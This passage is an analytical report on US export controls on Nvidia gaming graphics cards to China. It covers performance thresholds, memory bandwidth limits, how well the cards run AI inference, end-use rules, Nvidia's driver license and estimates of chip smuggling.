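The exemption gives makers some control over how BIS classifies their products. BIS has been less trusting elsewhere, requiring factories that make or package advanced chips for designers it has not approved to presume that those chips are upper-tier data center products. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

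The exemption also waives the density test, which BIS designed to prevent buyers from using many slower chips in place of fewer fast ones. Two RTX 4090 Ds together have a TPP of about 9,400, nearly twice the limit. The slow link between them makes them poorly suited to training, but they can serve two groups of users as well as one faster card could.

An older entry for computers, 4A003, does add up performance across chips. BIS confirmed in 2023 that it still applies alongside the newer one. However, it measures the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific computing, which Nvidia's gaming cards do very slowly. Eight RTX 4090 Ds in one machine would score under 10, below the limit of 29, which was then about to rise to 70.

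### How number formats change the result

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second and the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion. This two-and-a-half-fold gap overstates the newer card's advantage, because its figure is for 4-bit numbers, which take less work to process than the 8-bit numbers used for the RTX 4090. Both figures also include the sparsity shortcut, which BIS does not count.

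Halving each figure removes the shortcut, and multiplying by the bit length gives the TPP:

- RTX 4090: 1,321 ÷ 2 × 8 ≈ 5,280
- RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 6,700
- RTX 5090 D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

Measured by TPP, the RTX 5090 is only about 27% faster than the RTX 4090. Mistaking its advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second for a dense 8-bit figure would give a TPP of about 26,800, well above the H100's. For cards that Nvidia advertises this way, the TPP limit of 4,800 corresponds to an advertised 2,400 trillion operations per second, and the RTX 5090 D is advertised at 2,375.

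The RTX 5090 D has the same silicon as the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware lists both with 680 tensor cores and the same clock speed, memory and ordinary graphics performance; only the AI performance figure differs. Before the launch, TechPowerUp reported from a leak that Nvidia would lock features through firmware, and HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* compared the expected limit to the one Nvidia had used against cryptocurrency mining. The identical specifications fit those reports, so the legal status of the RTX 5090 D probably depends on software. For the RTX 4090 D, Nvidia had disabled some of the cores.

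TPP also obscures a difference between gaming cards and server cards. BIS uses whichever number format gives a chip its highest score, so the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a server card with the same silicon, score only about 10% apart. But when an AI model trains on 16-bit numbers, the chip usually keeps its running totals in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors, and Nvidia runs its gaming cards at half speed in this mode. If BIS scored only that mode, the RTX 4090 would drop to about 2,640, while the L40S would stay near 5,800. This would separate the two cards for training without relying on how Nvidia markets them.

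### The April 2025 letter and the 24-gigabyte card

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to the securities filing in which Nvidia disclosed it. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the same controls applied to AMD's MI308.

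Read literally, that wording does not cover gaming cards, since the H20 has about 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the RTX 5090 D has 1,792. But the limits Intel gave its Chinese customers were much lower. The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025) lists them as 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for input and output, or 1,700 for the two combined. TrendForce gives the same numbers, but both outlets were relaying a single Financial Times report.

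Nvidia's next card for China is good evidence that the memory bandwidth figure is right and that the government applied it to gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia planning new RTX 5090 'DD' variant for China* reported, partly from leaks, that the restrictions now covered the RTX 5090 D and that Nvidia was preparing a replacement. The replacement, the RTX 5090 D v2, came out in August 2025 with a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, 4% below the limit.

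None of Intel's three limits concerns memory capacity, although news reports emphasized the cut from 32 to 24 gigabytes. Bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. The RTX 5090 D has 512 lines carrying 28 gigabits per second each, which is 1,792 gigabytes per second after dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes. Nvidia cut the v2 to 384 lines, which lowered its bandwidth to 1,344 gigabytes per second. Each memory chip uses 32 lines and holds 2 gigabytes, so the cut also removed four of the sixteen chips, or 8 gigabytes. The v2 also stays under the combined limit, because its expansion slot adds only about 128 gigabytes per second.

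In theory, Nvidia could have met the limit and kept all 32 gigabytes of memory by slowing the memory from 28 to 21 gigabits per second per data line, which would also have produced a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. Memory capacity determines how large a model fits on a card, so a limit on bandwidth alone does not stop a manufacturer from selling lower-bandwidth cards that hold large models.

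The government notified companies individually instead of publishing a rule, and a notice of this kind binds only the company that receives it. The published entry does not require a license for an independent trader in Singapore to ship an RTX 5090 D to Shanghai, because the card's TPP is below 4,800. The memory limit changed what Nvidia makes for China, but it probably gives customs officers no grounds to stop a reseller.

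The letter may have made the rules for the full RTX 5090 stricter for Nvidia than for other exporters. The card exceeds 1,400 gigabytes per second, so if the limit applies to it, Nvidia needs a license on that ground too. The procedure that lets exporters ship gaming cards on advance notice does not override most license requirements that BIS imposes because of how a product might be used, for example in a supercomputer. Nvidia therefore probably can't use the procedure for the RTX 5090, while an exporter that received no letter probably can.

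### The January 2026 limits

The April 2025 limits determine whether a company needs a license. BIS uses the January 2026 limits, a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, to determine which applications it reviews case by case.

BIS wrote the definition of bandwidth broadly enough to include graphics memory, the type on gaming cards, as well as the stacked memory in data center chips. Both restricted gaming cards are far inside the limits:

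| Product | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Above 1,400 GB/s (April 2025)? | Inside both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 24 | 1,008 | No | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 32 | 1,792 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 96 | 4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The numerical limits are easier to meet than the other conditions for case-by-case review. BIS offers this review only for exports from the United States. It kept the presumption of denial for reexports and exports from other countries, and companies assemble most graphics cards in Asia. An American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment before the shipment leaves. The applicant must also describe the final recipient's physical security and customer screening, and list any users in China who will rent the chips remotely.

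A data center operator buying a thousand H200s can supply all of this, but a chain of computer shops in Guangzhou can't say who will be using its RTX 5090s next year. BIS apparently had large deals in mind, since it expected the change to bring only about 100 more applications a year. Gaming cards qualify on performance, but the conditions make the policy nearly useless for retail sales.

The January limits also show how much a threshold can depend on policy. In April 2025 the government treated 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth as enough to require a license. Nine months later it was willing to consider chips with more than four times that bandwidth. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Memory technology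 had not changed much in nine months, so the second reason probably explains more of the change.

### Should a threshold target inference?

The main argument for a memory threshold is that TPP ranks chips badly for inference. When a model answers one user at a time, its speed usually depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory than on how fast the chip calculates. The H20 has half the TPP of the RTX 4090 D but four times the memory bandwidth. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, described the H20 as weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training but suitable for inference. Under the 2023 tests, the RTX 4090 needed a license and the H20 did not, although the H20 has four times the RTX 4090's bandwidth.

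BIS designed those tests mainly around training, so the mismatch is not exactly a mistake. But BIS also cited the "deployment" of AI models in China as a concern, and deployment means inference. If that concern is serious, the tests should give bandwidth some weight. Since January 2026 BIS has had a published definition of bandwidth and a procedure for laboratories to check it, which it could build on.

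The usual objection to a memory bandwidth threshold is that it would restrict ordinary gaming and workstation products. How serious this is depends on where BIS sets the limit. A limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second would cover the RTX 5090 and professional cards with the same memory system, and almost nothing else that consumers buy, but it would miss the RTX 4090. To cover that card, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 1,000, which would also restrict AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card from 2019, but not Nvidia's RTX 5080, which has a bandwidth of 960.

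Gamers might not lose much at the higher threshold. In tests by the Chinese outlet Yesky, reported by 3DTested, the RTX 5090 D v2 ran *Hogwarts Legacy* at 297 frames per second, against 300 for the original RTX 5090 D, and *Borderlands 3* at high resolution at 161, against 164. The v2 has a quarter less bandwidth but ran these games only 1 or 2 percent slower. This is one set of tests on a handful of games, and a much lower limit would presumably slow games more, but it is evidence that a threshold can reduce a card's value for AI without spoiling it for games.

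Workstations are harder to separate from AI chips, especially if the threshold also limits memory capacity. Film editors, engineers and scientists need a lot of memory for reasons unrelated to AI, and Apple has sold desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes that the graphics processor can use. Another problem with limiting capacity is that Chinese workshops already change it after a sale. Adding data lines would be much harder for them because the circuits that drive those lines are part of the die.

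However, a bandwidth test could not replace the existing tests. Nvidia sells the L4 and L40S for AI servers, but both have less memory bandwidth than an RTX 4090, at about 300 and 864 gigabytes per second. A limit low enough to include the L4 would cover nearly every gaming card on sale. BIS would need to keep the data center criterion and add bandwidth as a second test that could bring a gaming card under control. A published limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second seems workable for that second test. But a buyer could still get a card with 1,344 gigabytes per second, three-quarters of the RTX 5090's bandwidth, so the gain for the United States would be modest.

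### Does every line invite a product just below it?

Critics of thresholds often say that any published number tells companies what to build next. Nvidia's record supports them:

| Limit | Product for China | Its figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip links of 600 GB/s (2022) | A800, H800 | 400 GB/s |
| TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2, for data center chips (2023) | H20 | 2,370 and 2.9 |
| TPP of 4,800, for gaming cards (2023) | RTX 4090 D | 4,707 |
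| TPP of 4,800, for gaming cards (2023) | RTX 5090 D | 4,750 |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s (2025) | RTX 5090 D v2 | 1,344 GB/s |

A threshold can still work when Nvidia designs chips just below it, provided the buyer loses enough by getting the permitted chip. That loss has varied a great deal. The H20 had 85% less TPP than the H100 but more memory bandwidth, and Chinese companies wanted it badly. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the license requirement arrived. The problem with the H20 came more from BIS basing the threshold on training speed than from Nvidia designing a chip to meet it.

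The performance cut for gaming cards sold in China has grown because the limit has stayed at 4,800 TPP while new cards have become faster. The RTX 4090 D has 11% less TPP than the RTX 4090, and the RTX 5090 D has 29% less than the RTX 5090. If the limit doesn't change, the Chinese version of the next top card will probably be cut further. Cheaper cards will also eventually reach the limit. The RTX 5080 is at about 3,600, so a successor one-third faster would need BIS authorization for China. BIS would then have to choose between raising the limit and restricting cards that many more people buy.

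The government can also require a license for chips designed to stay within its published limits. AMD designed an AI processor for China to comply with the rules, but officials told the company in 2024 that it was still too powerful and needed a license, according to Fortune (2024), which relied on unnamed sources. The H20 letter had a similar effect a year later. This discretion makes it risky to design chips right up to a limit, and it is expensive for companies that believed they had complied. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

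Discretion works for a few large chip designers that BIS can contact directly, but not for resellers, who need a published number or a list of product names to know what they may ship. Customs officers need the same thing, though even a published number may not help them much. The RTX 5090 and RTX 5090 D have the same die, memory and number of cores, so an officer inspecting a shipment has to trust the labels or plug in a card and measure its performance.

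## How useful are gaming cards for inference, and can a rule reach that use?

A single RTX 5090 can run an AI model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) faster than anyone can read the output. The card does much worse when the model is too large for its memory or when many people hold long conversations with the model at once. Export rules have little influence over how the card is used, because BIS decides on a license before the card ships and nobody has to report what it computes afterward.

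### The two stages of inference

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt, in a stage called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can load some of the model's parameters from memory once and use them on every token. The speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

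The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must read the parameters from memory again for every new token, and it does very little arithmetic with each parameter. Most of its arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data, so speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) confirms this split between the stages and reports that decode took most of the time when prompts were short, while prefill took most of it beyond a certain prompt length.

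TPP measures arithmetic speed, so it is a fair guide to prefill performance but a poor guide to decode. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A prompt of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, takes about 480 trillion operations. At their peak 8-bit rates, the RTX 4090 would take 0.7 seconds and the H20 would take 1.6 seconds. Real software is slower than this on both chips, but the RTX 4090 has a clear advantage in prefill.

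### One user at a time

The H20 wins easily at writing the answer. With one user, the maximum speed is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Companies often store a finished model's parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory, a step called quantization. At half a byte each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes. If the chip reads all of them for every token, the ceilings are:

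| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 1,008 | 67 |
| RTX 4090 D | 24 | 1,008 | 67 |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | 24 | 1,344 | 90 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 119 |
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 223 |
| H20 | 96 | 4,000 | 267 |

The H20 beats even the H100, and the RTX 4090 D ties with the restricted RTX 4090. A Chinese buyer who wants to run one model for one person loses almost nothing by choosing the permitted card.

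Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *Silicon Showdown*, measured actual speeds on an RTX 5090. They used prompts of up to about 500 tokens, had each model write 256 tokens, and averaged three runs. These are their results for the longest prompts:

| Model | Storage format | Share kept in the computer's ordinary memory | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16-bit | None | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4-bit | None | 151 |
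| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion | 6-bit | None | 151 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 3-bit | None | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4-bit | 25% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | 2-bit | None | 76 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | 4-bit | 28% | 4.7 |

The formula works reasonably well. The 3-bit version of Llama takes up about 27 gigabytes, which gives a ceiling of 66 tokens per second. The card reached 70% of that.

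GLM-4.7-Flash runs faster than the formula seems to allow because it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token uses only part of the model, in this case about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. Reading all 30 billion at 6 bits each would limit the card to about 80 tokens per second, but the chip reads much less per token. The whole model still has to fit in memory. This design suits gaming cards, which have fairly fast memory but not much of it.

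### Many users at once

With batching, a chip serving many users can read the parameters once to generate everyone's next token. With sixteen users, reading the same 15 gigabytes yields sixteen tokens instead of one. Total output rises with the number of users until the chip reaches another limit.

Memory is usually the bottleneck for inference on a gaming card. The card keeps a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for every new token in that conversation. Users cannot share these records, so batching does not help with rereading them. According to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this step stays limited by memory bandwidth however many users there are.

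In a typical model of 30 billion parameters without the mixture-of-experts design, the cache takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or 2 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. After loading the model, an RTX 4090 has 9 gigabytes left and an H20 has 81. Filling each chip with such conversations gives these ceilings:

| Chip | Conversations that fit | Data read per round of tokens (GB) | Total tokens/s |
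|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 4 | 23 | 175 |
| RTX 5090 | 8 | 31 | 460 |
| H100 | 32 | 79 | 1,360 |
| H20 | 40 | 95 | 1,680 |

The H20 outperforms the RTX 4090 by a factor of four with one user and nearly ten with a full load. A company that runs a chatbot for millions of people would therefore much prefer H20s, even at several times the price per chip.

Gaming cards do better on short exchanges. Each exchange has a small cache, so hundreds of users can fit on a chip and arithmetic speed starts to matter again. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modeling study, found that arithmetic rarely limits decode except with large batches and short conversations, and *SPAD* (2025) also found that arithmetic matters more in large batches. At 60 billion operations per token, the H20's 8-bit arithmetic limits it to about 4,900 tokens per second. The RTX 5090's arithmetic limit is near 14,000, although its memory would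 keep it from reaching that rate. For a job like sorting millions of short messages, an RTX 5090 might match an H20.

*SPAD* also proposes building separate chips for prefill and decode. A Chinese company could do the same with chips it already has, using gaming cards for prefill (reading prompts) and H20s for decode (writing answers). It would have to send each conversation's cache from the gaming cards to the H20s, which is feasible over a fast network but takes extra engineering.

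Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested how well gaming cards could serve a small or medium-sized company. One RTX 5090 running a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B handled 64 simultaneous short requests at 4,678 tokens per second in total, or about 73 per user. With eight users asking about 8,000-token documents, the total fell to 411 tokens per second, and with 16,000-token documents it fell to 232. The 4-bit format lowered the model's accuracy on standard tests by about 2 percentage points.

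They put the full cost at roughly 2 to 9 cents per million tokens, including electricity at American prices and the price of the card spread over two years. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which they considered comparable to the smaller models they tested, cost about 23 cents at the time. At 30 million tokens a day, a $2,000 card would pay for itself in 292 days. A gray-market buyer who paid twice as much would need about 19 months, which a business might still accept. The estimate leaves out staff and the rest of the computer, so the real saving is smaller, but the gap is wide enough that gaming cards probably make commercial sense for small models.

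### Models too large for one card

When Javat and Kazakov moved a quarter of the 70-billion-parameter model into ordinary memory, its speed fell from 46.5 to 2.3 tokens per second. The card reaches ordinary memory through the expansion slot, which carries 32 to 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,792 for the card's own memory. A quarter of the 4-bit model is over 10 gigabytes, so fetching it for every token would limit the card to about six tokens per second even at 64 gigabytes per second.

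The computer's main processor could do that part of the work without sending the parameters to the card. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) found that moving data accounted for most of the delay on a desktop computer, but that the graphics card computed more than 100 times faster than the processor. During prefill, it could be more than 1,000 times faster. Dividing the work carefully between the two helps, but neither method is nearly as fast as using a card with enough memory.

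A second card solves the memory problem and can be used in two ways. In the first, each card holds half of the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation. Little data passes between the cards, so the slow link hardly matters. But each token goes through one card and then the other, so a single user's answer comes no faster than one card's memory bandwidth allows. Two RTX 5090s could hold the 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 this way and generate up to about 40 tokens per second.

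The other method divides every layer between the cards so that both work on the same token. They then have to combine their results at every layer, which is where data center chips gain from their fast links. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbors at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and an RTX 5090 at about 128. Knoop and Holtmann tried this method with two RTX 5090s:

| Task | Model | One card (tokens/s) | Two cards (tokens/s) | Change |
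|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents of 8,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B | 411 | 530 | +29% |
| Documents of 8,000 tokens | Gemma3-12B | 346 | 393 | +14% |
| 64 short requests | Qwen3-8B | 4,678 | 4,466 | −5% |
| 64 requests across three customized versions | Qwen3-8B | 1,683 | 1,492 | −11% |

Doubling the hardware improved performance by at most 29%, and made it worse on short requests. But these models fit on one card, so a sensible operator would run a complete copy on each card and divide the users between them, which would nearly double the output without a fast link. The lack of fast links is a serious drawback only when a model is too large for one card and its users also want quick answers.

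The rebuilt cards that Gamers Nexus found in Chinese repair shops offer another way around the memory limit. An RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory could hold the 4-bit version of Llama 3.3. If it kept its original bandwidth, it could generate up to 24 tokens per second, about ten times the speed Javat and Kazakov measured when part of the model sat in the computer's main memory.

### What this means for users in China

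Gaming cards are much worse at training large models than at running them. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, 32 times as much as 4-bit inference. The chip has to store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. An RTX 5090 can hold the full training state of a model with about 2 billion parameters, and larger models have to be spread over several cards that constantly exchange data.

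*Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained within that limit, on a cluster of RTX 5090s with a target budget of no more than $5,090. Its developers calculated that the RTX 5090 offered about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's H200, even though Nvidia halves the gaming card's speed in the mode that training normally uses. They also considered its small memory and lack of fast links between cards serious limitations. The result is useful to a university laboratory, but the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

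A Chinese user can run inference without training a model, because developers such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download and run offline. A military unit could use one or two cards to translate intercepted messages or summarize reports for a few dozen people. It could do nearly as well with RTX 4090 Ds. No realistic enforcement would keep a few hundred cards from a buyer with the Chinese military's resources, so the restriction probably does little to prevent uses on this scale.

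Export restrictions could matter more for large commercial services, which depend on total computing capacity. Matching one H20's memory bandwidth takes about four RTX 4090s or a little over two RTX 5090s, which use more electricity and leave more machines to maintain. Tens of thousands of smuggled cards would add noticeably to what a Chinese cloud company could offer, but a few thousand would not.

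Older chips also keep much of their usefulness for inference. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that each new generation of Nvidia data center chips raised speed at a given cost per token by only about 25%, while halving the number of chips needed. The estimate doesn't cover gaming cards, but it suggests that buyers who can't get the newest hardware can make up much of the difference by using a larger number of older chips. The number of cards reaching China therefore matters more than whether they include the newest model.

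### What end-use rules add

Most of the chip controls depend on what a product is and where it is going. BIS also has end-use and end-user rules, which depend on what the buyer will do with the product and who the buyer is. In principle, these rules could cover inference directly.

The main military rule is BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. Its definition of a military end user includes China's armed forces, its national police and any company whose work is intended to support military equipment. An army office counts even if it uses the card only for a payroll chatbot. For China, the rule adds a license requirement only for products on a particular list. But the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 already need a license for another reason, and BIS presumes it will refuse any application to export such products for military use.

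However, the requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the military purpose when the card ships. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs. A distributor selling 500 cards to a firm with defense contracts would struggle to claim it didn't know. But a shop assistant in Osaka who sells two cards to a tourist doesn't know what they will be used for and has no duty to find out.

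In a policy statement dated May 13, BIS (2025) warned that exporters may need a license if they know that a buyer will use advanced chips to train AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement defines training but does not mention inference. Inference for those purposes is still restricted, because the underlying rules on military intelligence and weapons cover any use. But an exporter who reads only the statement could reasonably conclude that a customer running finished models is a smaller risk.

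A practical argument for focusing on training is that large training runs are rare and need so many chips that a seller has some chance of noticing. Inference happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. A rule against inference would cover a hospital's appointment system as well as a missile laboratory, and the hardware would look the same in both.

BIS mentioned inference in January 2026, when it set the conditions for case-by-case license review. The facility receiving the chips must manage and limit the computing it rents to customers, "including AI model training and inference". A facility that rents out the chips must also promise not to pass on models trained on them to users not disclosed in the application. No similar promise covers a model's answers.

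The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies is based on computing power, so it applies whether those companies train models or run them. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when an exporter knows that a data center, or a group of linked ones, will supply the companies with more than 12 million TPP, which equals about 1,800 RTX 5090s. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

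Some of these rules continue to apply after delivery. BIS treats a change of end use as a "transfer" even if the card never moves, so an owner who switches a machine from harmless work to a prohibited purpose may need a license. Enforcing that requirement depends on detecting the switch. An inspector who visited a Chinese office could confirm that an RTX 5090 was there, but not what it had computed the week before, because the same card can run both games and a military translation model, and neither leaves a mark on the hardware.

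End-use rules are therefore more useful for punishing sellers than for controlling users. If investigators find messages in which a distributor discusses a military customer, the rules make it easier to prove that the distributor broke the law. They might also make large companies more careful about whom they supply. But they have almost no effect once a card reaches someone in China who is willing to lie about its purpose.

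### Nvidia's data center clause

Nvidia itself restricts how people use its gaming cards. A graphics card needs a driver, the software that lets a computer control it, and anyone who installs Nvidia's driver accepts a license agreement. The current version, dated February 25, 2025, licenses the software for GeForce gaming cards only on hardware the user owns, and not for "datacenter deployment". It also forbids users to provide commercial hosting services with the software.

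The clause is unrelated to export policy. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reported that Nvidia added it in December 2017, almost six years before the restriction on the RTX 4090, and said it forced data centers to buy Nvidia's more expensive professional cards or switch to its rival AMD. The original wording exempted blockchain processing, the work behind cryptocurrencies, and Nvidia still had a GeForce license with that exemption on its website in 2026. Cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming cards in bulk, and Nvidia evidently saw them as less of a threat to its server business.

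The license ends automatically if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then destroy every copy of the software. Nvidia can let a breach pass and still enforce the term later. But the agreement doesn't define a data center, so it is unclear whether twenty cards in a company's server room would count. Nvidia also has few ways to detect a breach. The agreement lets it collect details of the computer when someone installs the driver on Windows, but AI servers usually run Linux.

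People break the clause openly, and because it is a contract term rather than a limit built into the firmware, it does not stop the card from working. Knoop and Holtmann said in their paper that they rented their RTX 5090s through Vast.ai, an online marketplace where owners rent out their cards. A business that rents out GeForce cards appears to be providing the commercial hosting that the license forbids, yet the marketplace advertises these cards to the public.

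The clause probably discourages some companies. The largest American cloud providers rent out Nvidia's data center chips rather than GeForce cards, and they have good reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia because those chips are scarce. A Chinese operator with smuggled RTX 5090s has no supply relationship with Nvidia to protect. Nvidia could in theory bring a claim against it for misusing the driver, but BIS could not, because the license is a private contract. The license also requires users to obey US export law, but that does little to deter someone who is already breaking it.

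## How many restricted cards reach China?

Nobody appears to have estimated how many RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s have reached China in breach of US rules. Researchers have estimated AI chip smuggling in general, but based those estimates on cases involving data center chips. The evidence on gaming cards consists of a few purchasing records, what reporters saw in Chinese markets, and prices. The number is probably at least in the thousands, because Chinese factories have found it worthwhile to set up production lines that convert the cards for servers. The evidence does not show whether it is closer to ten thousand or several hundred thousand.

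### Epoch AI's estimate for data center chips

The most detailed attempt to measure the trade is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured here in dense 8-bit operations per second. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

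Epoch estimated the total in two ways and then combined the results. One estimate starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch listed a dozen publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up almost 90% of that: servers that employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted, and chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that Nvidia stopped supplying. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch discounted the total before scaling it up for cases that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation runs as follows:

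1. Epoch counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of each range lowers the total to about 190,000.
2. Epoch's median assumption is that 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves about 150,000.
3. Its median assumption is also that about 25% of diversion has come to light. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

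Epoch ran the full calculation many times with randomly drawn values and got a median of about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, since a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. There is little direct evidence for this rate. Epoch chose the median rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%).

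The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, a method Epoch took from Grunewald and Fist. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the 2024 total to about 144,000. With 2025 included, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

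Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch borrowed part of their model, so the three estimates support each other less than independent ones would.

These figures do not count gaming cards. Epoch AI's case tables list chips such as the A100, H100 and B200. By Epoch's measure, an RTX 5090 would be worth about 0.42 of an H100 and an RTX 4090 about a third. If smugglers had also brought in 100,000 RTX 5090s, they would have added 42,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of the median estimate. That is far smaller than the estimate's uncertainty, so the estimate is compatible with even a large trade in gaming cards.

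The method would also be hard to apply to gaming cards, because Epoch's list depends on prosecutors and journalists noticing a case. They are much more likely to notice a billion dollars' worth of servers than twenty graphics cards in the mail.

### What purchasing and trade records contain

Chinese universities and government bodies often publish their purchases, and some of those records name gaming cards. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined such records with trade and corporate data in a study published in September. It described three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China:

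| Pathway | Main evidence | What C4ADS found |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutes | Chinese government records, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China | Trade data, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
| Importers with obscure ownership | Corporate records | Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China |

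The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each on average, so most of them must have been data center chips. The shipments averaged about $268,000, which could be the price of a server full of data center chips or of more than a hundred RTX 5090s. The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, and C4ADS does not claim that all of it went to China.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips the documents named. The university purchases also cover only about six months. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same investigation, adds that buyers often bury restricted chips in large orders for many products. Private companies, which probably buy most of the gaming cards, have no general duty to publish their purchases.

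The fact sheet includes one order for gaming cards. Shanghai Maritime University sought ten RTX 4090s and two A800 data center chips for a system to control a container terminal remotely. The university has supplied a ship design institute that ultimately belongs to China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned defense manufacturer. The military link is weak because the stated purpose was civilian and the university had not yet awarded the contract.

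The evidence of a completed purchase is better at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a leading Chinese center of AI research. *Deep Learning* (2026), a study of 54 procurement records by WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business data, reports that Tsinghua awarded contracts for chips including the A100, H100 and RTX 5090 between November 2025 and May 2026. Several of its suppliers also had relationships with military organizations, universities linked to the defense industry, or companies on the US Entity List. An awarded contract does not prove delivery, but a university would probably not keep awarding contracts if none of the chips arrived.

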